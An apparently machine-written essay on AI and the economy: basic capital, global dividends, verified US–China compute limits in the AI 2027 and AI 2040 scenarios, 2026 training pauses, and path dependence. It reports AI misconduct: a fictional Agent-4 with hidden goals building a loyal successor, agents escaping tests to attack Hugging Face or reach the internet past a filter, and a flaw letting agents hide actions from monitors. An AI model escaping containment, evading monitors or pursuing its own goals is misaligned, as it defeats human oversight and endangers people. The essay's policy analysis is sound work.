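Cash is quick to pay out, and people can spend it on what they need most. But it depends on each year's budget, so a future government could cut it. Shares are harder to take away, and their dividends grow with company profits. If capital income triples, a household with a fixed payment of 10 still gets 10, while a household whose shares paid 10 now gets 30. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, favour giving everyone an ownership stake for when wages no longer spread prosperity well.

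A public fund that buys shares at the market price pays for the profits investors already expect, so it earns unusually high returns only if AI proves more profitable than they expect. A tax that companies pay in shares would give the public a stake without having to buy it. Families in financial trouble might also sell their shares cheaply and end up with nothing, and Epoch AI notes that the government may restrict sales to prevent this.

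Giving people more money or shares does little if goods are in short supply. If ten families want homes and there are only nine, giving each family more money or shares raises the price of a home, and one family still goes without until a tenth is built. In cities where planning rules prevent construction, those rules could limit shared abundance more than wages or ownership do.

### Countries that own little of the AI industry

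A country can redistribute only the wealth it can tax or own. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, and he worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods. If robots in rich countries made those goods more cheaply, the poorer countries would lose income just as they needed money to buy AI services. Their governments could not easily tax the AI companies either, since the profits and data centres would mostly be elsewhere.

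Some poorer countries own minerals that an expanding AI industry would need, and they could become much richer. Others could attract tourists or sell services that people still want humans to provide. A country with none of these would gain from AI tutors and doctors only if competition kept prices very low, or if someone else paid.

Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend system for a future in which AI wealth is concentrated. This would remove the constraint of national ownership, but only if the countries with the wealth agreed to pay. Those countries may give far more to their own people. Webull reports that one plan would start at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 but pay adults elsewhere an average of only $1,200 a year, with China excluded. For many people in poor countries, $1,200 would still be a large increase in income, but they would have no vote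 in the country that paid it and would depend on its continued goodwill.

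## When do safety and agreement between states set the pace?

Any slowdown in AI that people choose for the sake of safety can end when they change their minds, just as payments that depend on another country's goodwill can end when its government changes its mind. Unlike a shortage of gas turbines, which delays every data centre that needs them, a ban on large training runs delays only the developers who obey it.

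A limit that governments choose can be the binding constraint as long as everyone complies. If they cap AI capability below what the available chips could support, adding chips won't raise capability, but lifting the cap will. How long the cap lasts depends on whether each side can check that the other is complying and whether either would gain by cheating.

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully and loses C if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating pays on average when

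(1 − p)G > pC

If G, the gain from cheating undetected, is 100 and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, any penalty above about 11 makes cheating a loss on average. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 100. With AI, the size of G is in dispute. A government that expects to control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best people at almost everything) may see it as a route to lasting dominance, while one that expects to lose control of it has little reason to build it in secret, even without inspections.

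### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race that neither safety nor agreement between states limits. The scenario, published in April by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. Each model helps build the next. By autumn 2027, a model called Agent-4 does research faster than the staff can follow, and they find evidence that it has goals of its own.

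The two endings diverge on one decision, whether a committee of company leaders and government officials keeps using Agent-4 or stops to investigate. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity.

In the slowdown ending summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the United States pools its computing power and brings in outside researchers and oversight. OpenBrain returns to designs whose reasoning people can read, so researchers catch dangerous goals as they emerge. They build a superintelligence that answers to an oversight committee. China's superintelligence is weaker and doesn't share its makers' goals, and the United States wins cooperation by offering China resources in space.

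This slowdown lasts only a few months, and the United States can risk it because it has more computing power than China. It needs no treaty or inspectors. But it leaves a handful of people in charge of the most powerful system in the world, and it works only if the US lead lasts longer than the safety research takes. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the slowdown a desperate gamble that the story allows to succeed, not a strategy.

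### A deal that delays superintelligence by ten years

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends but does not forecast. In it, a verified agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Even if it did happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

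Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the US government makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when cheating benefits it. So the scenario can test whether China would have reason to accept and keep the deal, but not whether Washington would offer it.

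The deal follows a series of frightening AI incidents and a presidential election dominated by AI. Both countries declare their computing power, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish how they train their models and let others see what their research clusters are doing. Companies keep customers' conversations private and don't release model weights, the files needed to run a model independently.

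From the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that outperforms top human experts. For the next several years, large numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. If the systems haven't solved it by 2040, the pause can continue.

In the scenario's model, AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in two months without a deal, according to a passage quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. The agreement is therefore the binding constraint on capability for most of the decade. More chips would add AI workers, but making each one more capable would require a higher ceiling.

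### Counting the chips

The checks rely on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. The two governments order those companies to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories. They also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Alexander reports an estimate that the tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

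Monitoring devices that both sides would trust don't exist yet, and Alexander expects them to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a shared data centre that both sides trust to check records without exposing secrets. The report predicts greater technical and political barriers for other kinds of AI work.

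The remaining 1.5% of chips could supply a secret project. In a reply below Zvi's article, a commenter who appears to speak for the Plan A team says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040. These figures are rough, and *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

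Chip counts also matter less if someone finds a much more efficient way to build AI. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread argued that publishing all research makes this more likely, since researchers spread most past advances by giving their ideas away. He would make it a crime to share advanced methods outside a vetted group. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, though he was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another participant pointed out that even with secrecy, the two governments could both know of a method that needs few chips, and each could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing.

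The audited data centres are also meant to contain the AI inside them. Their outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries watch one another and report anything suspicious to people. Some readers doubt that any containment could hold millions of expert-level minds for years. Alexander accepts that it would fail against a superintelligence, so the ceiling has to stay below that level until alignment research succeeds.

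### What happens if the deal breaks

The world keeps building data centres under Plan A, so a race that began after the deal collapsed would be faster than one that began today. Kokotajlo says the racers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the seriousness of this problem depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra data centres could cause one.

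Plan A proposes that each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move towards the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips there to keep them out of American hands. The United States likewise destroys its chips in Mongolia. Both sides then have roughly the compute they started with, so neither gains much by leaving the deal. In the formula above, the loss C is very large and doesn't depend on inspectors finding a hidden laboratory.

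This would deter a government that believed the chips would be destroyed. By the mid-2030s, however, those data centres would be doing most of the economy's work, and a leader might hesitate to destroy them, or might gamble that the other side would hesitate. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building the data centres is a mistake unless faster growth in compute brings large benefits and both verification and the mutual destruction of compute are reliable.

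### Why output still grows

The ceiling limits how capable each AI system is, but not how many there are. Kokotajlo describes the expert-level systems as like people, but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. They design factories and direct robots, which build more robots. According to a footnote in *AI 2040*, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

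Such growth is faster than Binder's central estimate for an automated economy in which people consume part of the output, so it requires something like his later, more optimistic assumptions about machinery to hold.

Governments limit this growth too. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, and China would have good reason to leave the deal. The countries therefore hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute. They also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, where inspectors from all sides can watch for biological weapons and other dangerous products.

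### Sharing the gains and the power

By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Money from the permits pays for a citizen's dividend that replaces lost wages. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold rise in two years. An economy that doubled annually would only quadruple in that time. These dollar figures are a poor guide to what a household could buy, because the dividend is tied to compute and the scenario adjusts the figures for rapidly falling prices. They are an even worse guide to what it could buy of goods that stay scarce, such as land.

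According to the footnote, the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, partly because of the dividend. Countries other than the two leading powers get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. They have observers in the system but no real vote, so they would still depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

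Transparency is supposed to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. If every developer can study the leader's methods and none may exceed the ceiling, the others catch up, and customers can choose between similar products. Anyone can also see what values a company trained into its models. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems control over a few decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership keep control of ordinary policy. A mistake about alignment might then be impossible to reverse.

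### Slowing down or stopping

If AI is this dangerous, governments could stop developing it, an option *AI 2040* calls Plan S. The AI Futures Project recommends against it mainly because agreements don't last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before they collapsed, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. If a pause ended without any progress on alignment, the race would resume, perhaps on worse terms.

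This argument depends on how quickly the deal is likely to fail. The commenter on Zvi's article puts the chance that Plan A collapses or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. Spread evenly over 11 years, that is a risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, a shutdown meant to last 25 years would have nearly an 80% chance of failing early. If the risk were only 1% a year, that chance would fall to about 22%, and waiting would look much better.

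The alternative to waiting is to let expert-level AI help with the research, which is useful only if its work can be trusted. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but finds it plausible that a billion fast, honest AI researchers could do it in a few years. However, systems that were already deceptive might produce flawed research that looked sound. He and his colleagues say Plan S might be better, and that readers should prefer it if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would add danger without helping much.

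Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research but leaves today's safe applications available. They acknowledge that this would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's lead, hurt financial markets and give governments powers they could abuse.

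Plan A would sacrifice less. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. The plan delays nothing compared with an economy where AI changes little, but it could delay medicines by several years compared with a safe superintelligence that arrived in 2030, and some people would die waiting for them. How much the plan would sacrifice therefore depends on how likely the faster path is to go well.

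### Objections to the economics and the politics

In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, James Pethokoukis calls the growth path absurd and predicts intense public backlash, noting that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. He describes growth of 50% in 2032, an average of 100% through 2037, and employment falling to 12%. Rodriguez and Cox instead give growth of about 85% by 2032–33 and employment of 8%, but his objection applies to either set of numbers. He argues that if the real economy can't grow like this, something in the story is wrong.

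Zvi also finds the projected growth optimistic, but replies that slower growth would barely affect the recommendation. He is right about the case for delay, which rests on the danger of superintelligence, not on how fast factories multiply. The political bargain depends more on growth, because rapid growth pays for the dividend and gives other countries a reason to join. With much slower growth there would be less to share, although fewer people would have lost their jobs.

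Other critics doubt that superintelligence is coming. Zvi agrees that anyone who holds this view should oppose Plan A, because its controls would then impose heavy burdens and prevent nothing. Ramez Naam thinks the threat is invented and the controls on computing are authoritarian. Zvi answers that governments imposed harsher restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But most of those restrictions ended within a few years, while Plan A's would last at least a decade.

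China might also refuse. The AI Futures Project reasons that China shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Zvi cites critics who think Beijing might accept equality but never a deal that kept America ahead. He accepts that if they are right, there may be no deal both countries would sign. China's incentive to accept a tie also weakens as it catches up. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, topped a well-known coding benchmark, though Pethokoukis notes that American models still led on broader measures.

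Even a signed deal would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each side would watch and deter the other but has no procedures for making decisions. Suppose China considers an AI system safe enough to raise the ceiling and the United States doesn't. Inspectors could confirm every fact about the system without resolving the disagreement. Kokotajlo's precedent is the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. But those allies were fighting a common enemy, and a government that sees AI mainly as a source of power may not see it as an enemy.

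*What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a related criticism. In the hypothetical failures in the scenario's own appendix, the monitoring works but people ignore the results. Regulators defer to companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want it to be true. Mutual destruction of compute punishes a country that breaks the agreement, but it can't help if both governments make the same mistake.

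An American president would first have to want the deal. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from leading AI companies, and its scenario assumes that a wise government overcomes it. One reader of the announcement thinks a government that took the danger seriously would be more likely to nationalise the companies. So far, few national politicians have taken up either idea. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates have avoided backing a pause, although midterm candidates from both parties have been quicker to support limits on data centres.

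### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a small test of chosen limits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), specifies that for two weeks the company paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to customers on 3 September.

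Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two companies' pauses overlapped, but each company was reacting to its own failures, and neither pause depended on the other.

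OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter and reached the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models and nearly all other work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During those 11 days Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's pause didn't delay its competitors' products, but those products came from earlier training, so we can't tell from them how fast either company was training during the pause.

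OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This delayed public access to the model but not necessarily research, since a company can keep studying a model it hasn't released.

| Measure | What it held back | Time it cost | Did rivals slow too? |
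|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; the second restarted on 28 August | Anthropic paused some work, for its own reasons |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests; riskier training | Several weeks, for that work only | OpenAI paused some work, for its own reasons |
| OpenAI, September | Training and most tool use of its top models | 11 days | Anthropic and Google brought out new models |
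| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Unknown | No agreement required it |
| Pledges on outside evaluators | Nothing directly | None | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | None | Six companies' leaders signed, but it sets no common pace |
| US–China talks | Nothing yet | None | No limit for either side to observe |

METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, it grows by about 6% in 11 days, so a complete 11-day stop by every company would have prevented at most that much growth, and only OpenAI is known to have stopped its frontier training. Researchers can also do other work during a pause. When OpenAI restricted its top models in August, other experiments used most of the freed chips.

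Outsiders had little ability to check any of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October. A rival that had paused in return could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not confirmed this. Inspectors at a rival power's data centres would have a harder job than reviewers invited in by a cooperative company.

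### Pledges, talks and laws

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and matched that commitment. Starting with evaluators is sensible, because companies can't safely agree on a pace until they can check one another's work. But evaluators don't slow anyone down unless a bad finding has consequences. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

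On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It sets no limit on capability or compute, and Trump said the same week that he would never "stifle" AI.

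The talks with China are also at an early stage. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could build the habit of sharing information, which a later deal would need, but it doesn't require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or delay a training run.

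The firmest limit of the year was New York State's one-year moratorium on new very large data centres, reported by Pethokoukis. Unlike the companies' pauses, it is legally binding, and inspectors can easily see whether someone is building a data centre. But it covers only one state, so developers can build elsewhere. Pethokoukis expects such rules to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, and so to benefit Chinese companies.

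Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own industry first and then invite China to do the same. One of his proposals would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American advances. If he is right, the US would lose less of its lead by acting alone than most politicians fear. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether Chinese progress slows when American progress does.

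## Do early events decide which future follows?

When OpenAI stopped training its top models for 11 days in September 2026, the only effect may have been an 11-day delay. But if a rival had used those days to take a lead that then grew by itself, the pause could still matter years later. Some scenarios assume that early events have such lasting effects. In AI 2027, for example, one committee decision determines whether humanity survives.

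A process is path dependent when early events change its long-run outcome even after their first causes have gone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses railway track as an example. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways with rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart and kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width, although engineers have usually favoured wider track.

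Path dependence means that an early event has a lasting effect, which distinguishes it from sensitivity to conditions and from delay. If high steel prices stop railway building and it recovers fully when prices fall, the outcome is sensitive to prices but not path dependent. A railway may delay replacing an obsolete locomotive because it has already paid for it, but the effect ends when the locomotive wears out. Stephenson's gauge outlasted his equipment because railways replace wheels and track at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones, and because builders of new lines want to connect them to existing lines.

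### An urn with a memory

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied path dependence using an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red two times in three. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The possible totals stay equally likely as draws continue, so when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 has the same chance.

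The share of red eventually settles, because each new ball changes it less. The first added ball moves the share by 17 percentage points, and the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a point. The share has no tendency to drift, since the chance of adding a red ball always equals the current share of red. *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) explains that the final share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that the early draws largely determine where. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, the final share will very probably be between 60% and 80%.

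Early interventions therefore have a much larger effect than later ones. Adding ten red balls at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 92%. Adding ten when the urn already holds 1,000 of each colour raises it only to 50.2%.

Other rules give very different results. Let x be the current share of red:

| Rule for adding a ball | Chance that the next ball is red | Long-run share of red |
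|---|---|---|
| Draw one ball and add its colour | x | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Draw three balls and add the majority colour | About 3x² − 2x³ | 0 or 1 |
| Draw one ball; add its colour four times in five, otherwise the other colour | 0.2 + 0.6x | Always 0.5 |

Under the majority rule, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 65% chance of gaining the next one, so leads tend to grow until one colour has almost everything. Arthur and colleagues use this rule to describe a chemical reaction. The last rule is a version of their example in which new firms sometimes settle outside their parent company's region. If 90% of the balls are red, the chance of adding another red is only 74%, so red's share falls. The share returns to 50% after any shock.

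The return to 50% can be slow, because the distance from 50% shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.4), where N is the number of balls. If the share is 90% when the urn holds 100 balls, it will still be about 70% when the urn holds 570. Someone who stopped observing at that point could easily think the lead was permanent, even though it was shrinking.

### When buyers follow other buyers

Arthur applied this idea to technologies that improve as more people use them in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Puffert gives a numerical version in which half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. At equal levels of use, each buyer values the preferred technology 2 points more, and a technology gains 1 point of value for every ten adoptions. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another buyer. The order in which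 the first buyers happen to arrive decides which technology wins.

If adoption made a technology less attractive, the shares would return to a predictable level. Hydroelectric power works this way, because developers use the best dam sites first and later ones cost more.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 points at first and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. B is better once each has more than 30 adoptions, but the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, and A's lead grows with each later buyer. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that B's owner could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. On these figures, the owner would have to give the first 20 buyers about 60 points in total. If the owner waited until A had 80 adoptions, the total needed to win buyers over would be about 330.

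*History Matters* points out that the urn model leaves out such strategies. So lock-in to a worse technology is most likely when nobody owns the better one, or when nobody can tell early enough which is better. Puffert argues that poor foresight is typical of the real cases.

### What keyboards and reactors show

The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Teachers then developed touch typing for QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. Rival manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905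 the main rivals began offering QWERTY.

David believed the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert agrees that the experiments were dubious. He reports estimates of Dvorak's advantage that range from at most 2–6% to about 10%, and accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. But he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons spread QWERTY.

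The case is good evidence that a standard can outlast its original purpose, but weak evidence that lock-in causes large losses. David wrote that one story could not show how common such cases are.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes a case with higher stakes, in which the US Navy developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, to power submarines. This gave the design a large head start when a civilian market emerged, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate. According to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make their gas-graphite design the world's standard and sold the last one in 1967.

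The history of light water reactors shows that an early lead can survive determined competition from other governments, but not that small accidents decide the future, since the Navy's programme was large and deliberate. Cowan considers light water reactors inferior, but this is hard to prove because the alternatives were never developed as much.

### Does a research lead compound?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best AI should pull further ahead. This happens in models with a strong research feedback loop, but the available data don't show it yet.

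Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The 90% confidence interval for the newer gap is 7 to 11 points, so closed models' lead may have grown slightly or not at all. Some earlier leads lasted longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took over a year to match GPT-4, and that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but did not fully catch up.

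The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

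The true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus more on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies with the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates a lag of only 3.4 months for one recent open model, but the best closed model was well ahead of both that model and the closed model it matched.

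Followers can catch up with a leading AI company in several ways. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff, and train their models on the outputs of better ones. They can also skip experiments that the leader has shown to fail. Capability gets cheaper as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

The lead has also shifted among the closed developers. Among the released models that Epoch AI lists, OpenAI had the highest score in August 2025, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI in March. The differences were often smaller than the margin of error. If any company's lead was compounding during those months, it was too small to keep the company clearly ahead.

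But the gap in capability could grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. In the earlier example of a software intelligence explosion with r = 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the fifth takes three. A follower four months behind would trail by a third of a doubling at first and by more than a full doubling later. A leader could also keep its best models for internal research, which would make them harder to copy and keep the gap from showing up in public tests.

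How much a lead matters depends on what its owner can do while it lasts. For harms that require a fixed level of skill, a lead only delays the danger. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open model for cyber tasks, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A closed model that could do this six months earlier would give defenders six months to prepare. If a leader could instead use those months to disable its rivals, the lead would have a permanent effect.

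### Do chips and software favour the methods already chosen?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks benefited from graphics chips that companies had designed for video games. Once a method succeeds, engineers build chips and programming tools for it, which makes it an even better choice for the next researcher.

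AI has the three features that David considered crucial to QWERTY's dominance. Chips, software and engineers' skills have to fit together, each new user makes it more worthwhile to improve the shared tools, and the investment is hard to reverse. These features make it plausible that early events can lock in one method, but the support for this comes from theory and analogy. Measuring the effect would require giving a neglected method its own chips and software, then comparing it with the dominant method at the same cost.

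Lock-in will probably be weaker for AI chips than it was for keyboards. Chips become obsolete within years, so existing hardware alone would only delay a switch. No single typist or office could change the keyboard standard, but a large AI company can design a chip, write the software for it and train its own models on it. The company therefore receives most of the benefit of switching and can act as the sponsor in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. AI that writes software should also make it cheaper to move programs to a new kind of chip.

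Lock-in may end when the dominant method stops working well. Puffert describes farmers who could not switch from pesticides to predatory insects because chemicals drifting in from neighbouring fields made the insects unusable. New pests and resistance to pesticides sometimes ended this lock-in. Similarly, companies would have more reason to pay for an alternative if current AI methods stopped improving. Lock-in is more dangerous if the methods keep improving just enough to discourage the search for something safer or more efficient.

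### Do early owners and rules last?

Britain's coal wagons show how ownership can preserve a bad arrangement. In the mid-nineteenth century, mines owned small railway wagons, which suited both the mines and the railways. Regulations required railways to carry these wagons at set rates or pay the mines compensation. By the early twentieth century, larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%, according to research by Scott that Puffert describes. But a railway would have had to compensate the wagons' owners, and would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

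A comparable right in AI might be a permanent permit to use compute, given free to today's companies. The permit would remain valuable even if a company lost its technical lead, and the company would have reason to oppose any reform. This is only an analogy, since AI companies and the rules for them are too new to show what lasts for decades. The wagons also suggest that a political decision can quickly end an arrangement that the market has long preserved.

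If all owners of capital earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of it, each owner's share stays constant. If larger owners earn higher returns, wealth becomes more concentrated, as in the majority rule for the urn. With equal returns and reinvestment rates, a government that takes 2% of everyone's capital each year and divides it equally would halve the differences in people's shares about every 34 years, or in less than seven years if it took 10%. Early ownership is therefore permanent only if nobody redistributes it, but slow redistribution could still leave one or two generations with very unequal shares.

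### Does the order of events matter?

AI might automate research before robots work reliably, or robots might come first. Suppose automated research doubles output and capable robots multiply it by ten. Output ends up 20 times as large in either order. During a five-year gap between the two, output would be twice its original level if research came first and ten times if robots did. The order has a permanent effect only if something that happens in those five years is hard to undo.

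If AI automates research before physical work, AI companies may have extremely capable systems while still relying on people to build data centres and run factories. Those workers could bargain for a share of the gains, and governments would have time to write rules before machines could replace most of them. If robots come first, physical workers could lose this bargaining power earlier, but cheap goods and machines might spread widely before any company had a large research advantage. Nobody has observed either order, so these are arguments about what might become fixed after one kind of work is automated and before the other is.

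The order of events seems to have mattered for nuclear reactors. The Navy needed compact reactors before electricity companies needed cheap ones, and the design chosen for the Navy carried over to power plants. AI could follow the same pattern if companies build their methods and tools around programming and then apply them to management or medicine, where they suit the work less well.

The delay between capability and use matters too. If firms take ten years to put a new capability to work and rivals copy it within six months, the first developer gains little, because most of the market will still be undecided when the rivals arrive. But if AI can be used as soon as it is developed, for example to speed up its developer's own research, a six-month lead may be enough to change the outcome. A long delay is also risky, because society has to absorb years of progress at once if the obstacles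 to use suddenly disappear.

### Two readings of history

People also disagree about early events because they read the history of technology differently. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They trace the split to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating.

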